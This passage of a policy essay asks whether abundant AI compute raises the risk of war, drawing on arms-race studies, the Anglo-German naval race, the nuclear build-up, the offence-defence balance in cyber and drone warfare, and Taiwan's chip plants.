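| Diehl | 13 | 23% | 73 | 12% |
| Sample, one version | 53 | 26% | 204 | 8% |
| Newer data, rival states only | 95 | 21% | 2,229 | 8% |

If arms races made no difference, a gap as wide as Diehl's would appear by chance about three times in ten, and one as wide as Sample's about three times in 10,000. Both figures assume that disputes are independent of each other, which isn't true of disputes within the same world war. The newer data use a provisional measure of build-ups, but the result is close to Sample's.

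Arms races tend to come before wars, though much less reliably than Wallace thought. In Sample's count, about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and 17 of the 31 wars began without a race.

### What the counts leave out

All these counts cover only disputes that happened, so they miss any that an arms race prevented. In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs of states, 100 are racing and 100 are not. Arming deters most of the racing pairs, so only 20 have a dispute, and five of those go to war. Among the other 100 pairs, 60 have a dispute, and six of those go to war. A study of the disputes alone would find that 25 per cent led to war after a race and 10 per cent without one, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

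*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 without regard to whether a dispute followed. Rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arms races deterred conflict.

Hostility could still explain both the arming and the fighting. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. As an example of a spurious link, suppose disputes between bitter enemies have a 25 per cent chance of becoming wars, and those between milder rivals a 5 per cent chance, whether or not the states are racing. If bitter enemies account for 80 per cent of the disputes after races and 15 per cent of the rest, then 21 per cent of disputes after races become wars, compared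 with 8 per cent of the others. These percentages match the last row of the table, even though arms races have no effect in this example.

Gibler and colleagues tried to deal with this by modelling disputes and wars as separate steps, and they still found that arms races were associated with both. But a model can adjust only for the hostility that its data capture. *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl, studied arms races in the context of rivalry. Researchers still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are only a symptom of rivalry.

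A government may also arm because it expects a war, which should make arming look more dangerous than it is. Yet in *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found no short-run increase in conflict when countries spent more on their armed forces. Ten years after a 12 per cent rise in spending, the chance of conflict was 2 per cent lower, a fall from about 26 per cent to 25.5 per cent.

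But most of those conflicts were civil wars. Benmelech and Monteiro found no discernible effect on wars between states in their country data, and none on direct fighting between pairs of states. They did find a reduction when they also counted countries that supported each other's enemies, but that sample contained only 61 conflicts. The same 12 per cent rise was associated with a 3.6 per cent fall in the long-run risk for democracies and a 0.84 per cent increase for autocracies. Wars also had 1.8 per cent more battle deaths a year.

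These findings are compatible with those of Gibler and colleagues. Benmelech and Monteiro studied all increases in military spending, most of which aren't part of an arms race, while the earlier studies looked at rivals arming against each other. Military build-ups in general don't seem to make war more likely, but a race between rivals is at least a warning sign, whether or not it is a cause.

*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) may have the most relevant result for the United States and China. It found that mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major powers or two minor powers, but not in disputes between a major and a minor power. The pattern disappeared among major powers after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, but it is hard to test because major powers have rarely fought each other since 1945.

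### Arming for good reasons and bad ones

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, thinks it is more useful to ask whether arming was a state's best option. For a state that faces a serious threat, arming may be the best option even if war follows, because the build-up is a rational response to a danger that already existed. But a state can also arm when its situation doesn't require it, and provoke a rival that would otherwise have left it alone. Glaser calls this suboptimal arming and says it makes war unnecessarily likely.

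Glaser examined several build-ups of the twentieth century, including the German navy's before 1914, the Japanese navy's between the wars and the American nuclear arsenal. He concluded that nearly all the states had armed in ways that made them less safe. He attributed such mistakes to domestic pressures, such as those from interest groups that profit from the weapons.

How much a state needs to match its rival depends on more than their relative power. In GW Research (2012), Glaser points out that wide stretches of water make a country harder to attack, and that nuclear weapons can deter even a much richer enemy. By that reasoning, neither the United States nor China needs as much compute as the other to survive. The conclusion fails if Amodei is right that AI could find submarines or disable warning satellites, because a state that fell behind might then lose its deterrent. In that case,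 a build-out that would otherwise be reckless could be sensible.

### The dreadnought race

Germany passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet strong enough to make Britain accept Germany as an equal. He didn't expect to defeat the Royal Navy outright.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which the naval reference book *Jane's Fighting Ships* rated equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Britain had more of those older ships than any other country, so the new design wiped out much of its lead. From then on, Britain and Germany compared their fleets by counting dreadnoughts, and Germany could start almost level. Tirpitz planned three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain,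 1898-1912* (2015).

The British government had hoped to spend less, and in December 1907 the Admiralty proposed building only one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser the following year. After the German law of 1908, it asked for at least six dreadnoughts. That autumn Britain's naval attaché in Berlin warned that the Germans were building an extra battleship. In fact, a shipyard had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. The opposition campaigned with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually agreed to eight. To help pay for them, it proposed new taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909. The House of Lords rejected the budget, which led to an election and a constitutional crisis, but Parliament approved the money in 1910.

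Germany found the race harder to afford. Its national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, and its parliament resisted higher taxes. As Russia strengthened its army, the German government gave its own army priority over the navy from 1912. That year it offered to accept British superiority at sea if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. Britain refused because it already had that superiority and saw no reason to promise neutrality in return for it. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, which was 58 per cent of the British total and short of Tirpitz's target of two thirds.

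Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty from 1911, thought nothing would dishearten Germany more than proof that it would "only be more hopelessly behind", as quoted in the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*. He was largely right about the naval race. Britain, the richer country, built so many ships that Germany gave up trying to catch up, and the race had slackened before the war began.

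The naval race between Britain and Germany did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but it left the two countries hostile and suspicious, according to 1914-1918-online. Losing the race also made German leaders more afraid that their country would never be a world power, and that fear encouraged them to take risks in July 1914. Some historians of the Royal Navy think Germany mattered less to British planning than this account implies, since Britain also had an empire to defend against France and Russia.

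The case gives some support to people who want the United States to build an unbeatable lead in compute, because a leader can end a race by outspending its rival. But the defeated rival may then look for another way to avoid decline, and for Germany that was a war on land.

### The uranium that was not scarce

In 1945 American officials thought they might be able to keep the atomic bomb to themselves by controlling uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that good ore was rare and that the Soviet Union had very little of it. In 1944 the American and British governments had set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's supply, most importantly from the Belgian Congo. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but scientists who advised the government expected it to take only a few.

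The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Soviet teams found uranium in defeated Germany, and how mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia later supplied more.

Uranium had seemed scarce mainly because few people had looked for it. In 1948 the US Atomic Energy Commission began to offer guaranteed prices and bonuses for new discoveries. Prospectors searched the American West with Geiger counters, and within about ten years the commission was limiting its purchases because it had more ore than it needed. A plan to monopolise advanced chips may last longer, because replacing an ASML machine is much harder than finding uranium. But Groves wrongly assumed that a rival would have only the supplies he already knew about, and a government could make the same mistake about chips.

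In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. This plan to share material was also partly an attempt to get further ahead of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviets and "still improve our relative position".

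The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it never held enough nuclear material to slow the arms race. Atoms for Peace did help spread civilian reactors and training around the world, and some of that technology had military uses. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States.

### When bombs were few

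The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946. None was assembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together, according to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). A US war plan from December 1948 called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, which was more bombs than the United States had.

Americans also talked most openly about preventive war in these years. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that senior officials took such ideas more seriously than the public punishments suggest, because they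 expected the American advantage to disappear. In 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether the country might have a duty to start a war while it could still win. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

Bas and Coe's model predicts this kind of pressure on a leader about to lose a monopoly, although the United States didn't attack. In 1946 it had the only nuclear weapons, but too few to be sure of winning a war. By the late 1950s it had enough, but so many Soviet weapons might have survived an attack that starting a war would have been suicidal. The temptation was greatest between those dates, when the United States had enough weapons and the Soviet Union did not. If compute follows the same path, a large supply might eventually be safer than a small one, but the world would first have to pass through the dangerous period in between.

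### What plenty did

The American nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to about 18,000 in 1960, and passed 31,000 in the late 1960s. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 between them.

A larger arsenal is harder to destroy. A surprise attack that eliminates 95 per cent of a country's weapons leaves one if the country had 20, and 100 if it had 2,000. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito used a formal model to argue that some arms races can therefore lead to peace, and that disarming can lead to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* criticised the model's assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack or be deterred from one, and about what a nuclear war would be like.

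Secure retaliation depended on whether weapons could survive a first strike, as well as on how many there were. In the 1950s many American bombers stood on a few airfields, where one attack could have destroyed most of them. Submarines and hardened silos solved that problem in the 1960s. Britain, France and China have each relied on a few hundred weapons or fewer for most of their nuclear history, so the tens of thousands that the United States and the Soviet Union built were far more than deterrence required.

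Many of the extra weapons went to new uses. When bombs were rare, American planners reserved them for the most important targets. Once they were plentiful, the army wanted nuclear artillery shells, the navy wanted nuclear depth charges, and the United States put thousands of short-range weapons in Europe. Demand was elastic, in the sense used in the earlier discussion of prices. The new weapons made it more likely that a small war would turn nuclear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces on the island had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons, and the Americans planning an invasion did not know about most of them.

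War plans expanded too. Rosenberg describes how air force planners kept adding targets as their intelligence about the Soviet Union improved. They used the longer list to ask for more bombs, which let them plan a larger attack. The first combined American plan, finished in December 1960, assigned more than 3,000 weapons to over 1,000 aiming points. It would have struck China even if China had stayed out of the war. Eisenhower, who had approved much of the build-up, told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

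The abundance of nuclear weapons made a deliberate surprise attack much less attractive, which was a large benefit. But it also created more ways for a war to start by accident or grow out of control, and meant more people would have died in one. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but they came close enough in the Cuban Missile Crisis that luck may be part of the reason.

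### How data centres differ from weapons

Companies buy most AI chips because they expect customers to pay for using them, whereas Britain and Germany did not expect their battleships to earn money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would probably still be building data centres if China had no AI industry. Arms races come before wars partly because governments arm when they expect to fight. Chip orders from a growing cloud business are not evidence that a government expects to fight, so a rise in a country's compute should be a much weaker warning of war than a rise in its weapons.

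Governments cannot always tell a commercial build-up from a military one, which makes the distinction less reassuring. In 1908 the British attaché mistook a shipyard's effort to keep its workers for a secret naval programme, and an intelligence agency watching a new data centre has less evidence than he had. American companies and politicians also keep describing the build-out as a race against China, which makes a commercial explanation harder to believe.

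Commercial demand also changes how a race might end. Germany gave up the naval race partly because its parliament wouldn't pay for ships that brought in no revenue. A profitable data centre doesn't strain a government's budget in that way, so the build-out could continue long after a naval race would have become unaffordable. It could also collapse for reasons unrelated to security, if investors decide that AI companies will never earn enough.

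Each new generation of chips makes older ones less valuable, much as HMS *Dreadnought* made older battleships less valuable. Huntington argued in 1958 that races in quality are less likely to end in war than races in quantity, because each invention gives the side that is behind a new chance to catch up. Germany took that chance because it could build dreadnoughts in its own yards. The United States is using export controls to try to stop China from doing the same with chips, so in this case each new generation mostly helps the leader.

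More compute on both sides would not by itself produce the kind of stalemate that nuclear weapons did, so the most hopeful part of the nuclear comparison fails. Large nuclear arsenals made retaliation secure because a single surviving submarine can destroy cities, however many weapons the enemy has. A surviving data centre does not give its owner a comparable threat, at least with current AI systems.

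Steel mills and merchant shipyards may be a better comparison for compute than weapons are. They made countries richer in peacetime and let them arm quickly in a war, and a government could similarly take over commercial data centres in an emergency. The studies of arms races measured military forces and spending, so they provide little evidence on whether a rapid increase in such civilian capacity makes war more likely.

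## Does cheap AI capability favour attackers or defenders?

Cheaper AI makes it cheaper both to break into computer networks and to protect them. Whether states become safer depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Abundance here means a lower price for a given capability, and the conflicts considered range from sabotage by small groups to great-power war.

### Why easy attack might lead to war

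The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of defending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one. A lower ratio means attacking is easier.

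Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attack is easy, because each state then has more to fear from its neighbour's weapons and more reason to strike first. If defence is easy, a state can wait to see what its neighbour intends.

Machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage in 1914, although the First World War is the usual example of easy attack making war more likely. Most generals believed that attackers had the advantage. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations* (2022) explains that this belief also bound the great powers more tightly to their allies, because an ally left to fight alone might collapse within weeks. Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence may therefore matter more than the balance itself, and their beliefs about AI could easily be as wrong as those of 1914.

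Scholars also disagree about whether anyone can measure the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that people use the term variously for the incentive to attack, the amount of damage, the level of spending and the difficulty of the task, and argues that an overall verdict for cyberspace is unlikely to be much use. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is any meaningful balance that substantially affects how likely wars are.

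Even if cheap AI capability shifts the balance towards attack, the shift may not always do harm. In the model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and smaller. Fearon has suggested that easy attack makes war more of a gamble, which might deter cautious leaders.

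### What happens when both sides do more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that as an attacker and a defender scale up their effort equally, the balance often shifts, first in the attacker's favour and then in the defender's. A fixed ratio such as three to one instead implies that the balance stays the same when both sides double their effort.

One of their models is a ground invasion. For example, a border might have ten places where an attacker could break through, each with room for one unit of troops per side. The attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly.

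- With one unit each, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through.
- With two units each, the attacker fills two points and gets 1.2 through.
- With four units each, it fills four points but gets only 0.8 through.
- With five units each, the defender has half a unit everywhere, and nobody gets through.

The two armies remain equal in size as they grow. Small increases help the attacker exploit gaps in the defender's line, but larger increases let the defender close those gaps.

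Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Attackers and defenders can both search for flaws, but an attacker wants one that the defender hasn't found. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side independently has a probability p of finding each one. The attacker can then expect to find 10 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender has missed. If it needs only one, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

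| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Attacker's chance of having at least one | Usable flaws if the defender fixes only 40% of what it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 83% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 83% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% | 6.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 6.0 |

The second column follows Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, and the other two extend it. An attacker that needs only one flaw has a better than even chance of success until both sides are finding about 93 per cent of the flaws. Larger programs are harder to protect. If this program had 1,000 flaws, about ten would remain usable even when both sides found 99 per cent.

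The last column is the most worrying. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it, but someone still has to fix it. If the defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds, every improvement in search tools helps the attacker, and there is no turning point after which improvements help the defender.

Two other things affect when the turning point arrives. Defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. But attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help the defender.

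The pattern also depends on the defender being able to cover everything, which missile defence can't do. Suppose an interceptor stops its target four times in five. If an attacker fires 10 missiles at a site defended by 10 interceptors, two get through on average. With 100 of each, 20 do. Building more on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to block every path to the site.

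Other researchers doubt that defenders will benefit as the model predicts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result assumes defenders make the investment, which large technology companies probably will but many other organisations may not. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models the reverse order, in which the defender can start with an advantage that shrinks as it relies more on AI, because attackers then gain more from each improvement in their own AI.

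### Cyberattacks in 2026

The clearest evidence that attacking has become cheaper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Nobody had planted a way in, and an older OpenAI model failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) puts the median cost of a run at $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours, compared with 43 for GPT-6 Astra.

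AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in setting up the network gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. More importantly, the network had automatic protection but no security team, so the test can't show whether people would have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours and removed it. That omission may matter more as attacks get cheaper. In simulations from *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), when attacks cost least, the defender did best to spend all its extra money on dealing with break-ins quickly and none on finding flaws before attackers did.

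The test also measured only what attackers can do. Cheap runs could help defenders too, if a company can spend $168 to have the same model look for weaknesses before an attacker does. But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an AI agent try things and accept that some will fail, but a hospital can't let one experiment on its own systems.

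Outside the laboratory, AI has so far increased the discovery of software vulnerabilities much more than their exploitation. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that organisations had recorded 100,222 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of vulnerabilities. At that share, the number exploited would also have roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400.

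Another count suggests a smaller rise. Cisco Talos found that published flaws had risen 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, warns against dividing one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now register flaws. Neither count includes flaws that attackers use without anyone noticing, which are the ones a government would most want to save for a crisis.

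Attacks may be starting to catch up with the flood of new flaws. In early November the NCSC's chief warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). So far, then, cheap AI is mostly hurting organisations that had neglected basic security.

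### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by early November Anthropic's public list contained 37,966 findings, only 217 of which were marked as fixed. Since September the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings, while the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

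The list exaggerates the problem. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without appearing on it. Many findings are also unchecked and may turn out to be harmless. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidates, and calls human checking the bottleneck.

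AI could also write the fixes, but it was not reliable at this in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Their makers have since released better models, so the results may already be too pessimistic.

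Large companies have done much better than volunteers. By Talos's count, Microsoft used to publish about 100 security advisories a month but published 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited only one of those flaws. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That would be the first real sign of the turning point that Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted, at least for companies that can repair what they find. A small open-source project with two unpaid maintainers may be in the last column of the table for years, and many large companies use its code.

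### Cheap drones

Drones have made physical attacks cheaper too. In *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that armies used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many crude ones. Commercial electronics, cheap manufacturing and AI now give them weapons that are both accurate and plentiful, which Horowitz calls "precise mass". Poor states and armed groups can also get these weapons because the parts are cheap and widely sold.

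By most estimates, a Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities, costs between $20,000 and $50,000. A new Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. Several Gulf states rely on Patriots, so they faced the same price gap when drones hit data centres in the region in 2026.

A $4 million interceptor is good value if it saves a power station, so comparing its price with a drone's makes defence look more hopeless than it is. The greater danger is that defenders will run out of interceptors. The manufacturer delivered roughly 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, while Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones, including decoys, in July of that year alone.

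Ukraine therefore saves its Patriots mainly for ballistic missiles and uses guns, jamming and small interceptor drones against the Shaheds. The interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each, so a successful one costs less than the Shahed it destroys. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible, though far from certain, that defensive drones could eventually fill the air around a potential target, because they can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn. Ukraine's experience makes cheap interception look more realistic, but enough attack drones still get through to cause blackouts.

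Drones have had almost the opposite effect on the ground. Soldiers and vehicles near the front line are so exposed to small attack drones that neither army can easily gather a force large enough to break through. Although cheap drones have made cities easier to damage, they have also made land harder to capture, so they may have helped the defender by Glaser and Kaufmann's definition, which is about taking territory.

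### How long leaders have to prepare

Drones also show how quickly a cheap weapon can spread. Mexican drug cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures cited by Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They say that human skill in using such weapons, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far.

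*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a more hopeful account of how AI capabilities spread. As compute gets cheaper and software improves, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. But the companies and states that spend the most also get more for their money, so they usually reach each new capability first. They can use the time before others catch up to look for dangers and prepare defences.

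How much time defenders have depends on how much more the leader spends than a small group and how fast training costs fall. Suppose the leader spends 1,000 times as much on training, and the cost of training a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. The group could then afford to train a model as capable as the leader's current one in about 6.3 years (the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of 3). If the cost falls tenfold a year, it would take three years. At that faster rate, the gap would grow to five years if the leader also increased its budget a hundredfold.

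Different kinds of abundance therefore have opposite effects on the time available to prepare. A lower price for a given capability shortens it, while more compute for the leader lengthens it. Altman wants AI to be both cheap and plentiful, and the net effect depends on which happens faster.

The period is much shorter than these figures suggest, because followers don't have to train a model if someone else publishes one. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that in 2025 open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in internal evaluations, and that the gap had since narrowed. According to the report, this doesn't show how soon open models will match the larger jumps made later in 2026.

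A head start reduces the danger only if defenders can act before it ends. Project Glasswing is an attempt to use the preparation period, and by November it had lasted seven months. If open models catch up as quickly as they did in 2025, they will have similar abilities before volunteers have fixed most of the flaws on Anthropic's list.

Some capabilities may favour attackers however long the leader's head start. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where a better model may not easily find a cure for a harmful agent that a weaker model helped design. They also note that a lead gives little protection in a field where performance has nearly reached its limit, because followers will soon be almost as good.

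### Small attacks and great-power war

Cheap capability makes the biggest difference to people who previously had little of it. The United States and China could already afford skilled hackers, so a price of $168 matters less to them than to a criminal gang. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). We should therefore expect more small attacks, at least until ordinary organisations improve their defences, but it doesn't follow that great powers will want to fight each other.

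Cyberattacks don't capture territory, and a government may see them as an alternative to bombing. They could still make a crisis more dangerous, because a secret software flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody fixes it. If a defender finds and fixes a tenth of its remaining flaws every month, more than half of the flaws a rival has stockpiled will be useless within seven months. A government that expects war may prefer to use its stockpile while it still works. Finding and fixing flaws eventually makes everybody safer, but it could encourage early attacks in the meantime, much as the approaching end of a weapons monopoly does in Bas and Coe's model.

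Cheap weapons could also threaten the forces that great powers rely on to deter each other. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked several air bases, destroying or damaging bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not treat this as the start of a nuclear war, and it still had its submarines and land-based missiles. If one nuclear power attacked another this way during a crisis, and the victim could not tell who was responsible, the victim might treat it as the start of a nuclear war.

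Small wars can also draw in large states. Kempkey and colleagues question the common assumption that conflicts outside the great powers matter much less for catastrophic risk. They multiply the rate of such conflicts by the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that the fighting escalates, and the chance that diplomacy fails to calm it. They judge only whether AI is likely to raise or lower each factor, not by how much, but modest increases can compound. If AI raised the chances of great powers joining and of escalation by half, and doubled the chance that diplomacy failed, the risk would be 4.5 times as high.

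Those multipliers are invented, and 4.5 times a very small risk may still be small. Kempkey and colleagues' conclusions also depend on smaller states and armed groups obtaining advanced AI. No Cold War proxy conflict grew into a full-scale war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues credit this to direct communication between the superpowers, a shared understanding of each other's nuclear limits, and having hours to make decisions, so they don't take it as proof that the risk was low. AI could shorten the time for decisions, especially if both sides' weapons can respond faster than their leaders.

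## Do chip plants and data centres deter attack or invite it?

Compute abundance here means more chip plants and data centres, in more places, and conflict means anything from economic coercion to great-power war. These sites cost billions of dollars and can't be moved. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026, although some people think such a site protects the country around it, because nobody would want to start a war that destroyed the site.

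### The silicon shield

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for these chips deters an attack on the island. If China attacked, it would lose chips its own industries use. The United States would lose even more, which gives it a reason to defend Taiwan and Beijing a reason to expect it to.

The long peace in the Taiwan Strait is weak evidence that chip plants deter attack, because China also refrained from invading in the decades before TSMC opened in 1987.

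In *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, the Council on Foreign Relations accepts that the chips raise the economic cost of war for China, but doubts that they would prevent one. It expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. On this view, the prospect of losing the chips could deter China if the decision were close, but not if it had a strong political motive to attack.

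*Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022), a paper for the American think tank Defense Priorities, argues that Taiwan's chips are a weak motive for war as well as a weak deterrent. McCallion calls the plants a "hollow prize" because an occupying army couldn't keep them running without TSMC's engineers and foreign suppliers. But in 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said that China would have to seize TSMC if it faced sanctions like those on Russia.

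McCallion also doubts that the United States would fight for Taiwan's chips alone, because a war with China would harm it far more than losing its chip supply. If Beijing reasons the same way, it won't expect the United States to fight for them. Belief in the shield may also have made Taiwan less safe, since McCallion thinks it has probably contributed to the island's low defence spending.

### Stopping the plants instead of capturing them

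A state that only wants to deprive its rival of chips doesn't need to run the plants. In the Lawfare article *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that American export controls have strengthened this motive. China has less to lose from a war that stops the plants if it can't buy their best chips anyway. It could also gain, because the American lead in AI depends on those chips.

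The table uses invented numbers to show how export controls and new plants affect each side's stakes. It compares each country's yearly supply of leading chips before and after a war that stops production in Taiwan.

| Situation | American supply | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Open trade | 100 → 10 | 50 → 10 |
| Export controls | 100 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Export controls, and new plants in Arizona and Japan | 100 → 50 | 10 → 10 |
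| Export controls, and many more plants in China | 100 → 10 | 40 → 40 |

In a war, China would lose four fifths of its chips under open trade but none under export controls, and under controls the war would also wipe out a ten-to-one American lead. New plants in Arizona and Japan would preserve half of the American supply and a five-to-one lead, so China would gain less by stopping production in Taiwan. But the United States would also have less reason to defend the island. The last row looks worst for Taiwan, because China loses nothing and ends up with four times as many new chips as the United States.

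The example leaves out almost everything else China would lose in a war, including soldiers, trade and perhaps the Communist Party's hold on power. Even in the last row, chips alone would be a poor reason to invade.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry about timing. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in early 2025, but when they wrote that August, the chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. They thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Stopping the Taiwanese plants would damage American AI more before then than after, which could give China a motive to act early. Thompson wanted to weaken that motive by letting China buy Taiwanese chips.

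The Council on Foreign Relations expects American dependence to last for decades, partly because TSMC has said it will keep its research and most advanced production in Taiwan. If so, Beijing has no need to hurry for this reason. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also say that politics will matter more than AI in any Chinese decision about Taiwan, and that Chinese leaders may not believe in an imminent breakthrough.

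New plants change the stakes only if they make chips advanced enough to train AI. TSMC's older plants in Nanjing, China, and Kumamoto, Japan, make less advanced chips, which matter for cars but not for AI training. A leading-edge plant in Japan would give the United States another source of advanced chips outside Taiwan, but Chinese missiles can reach Japan much more easily than Arizona.

### Linked chokepoints

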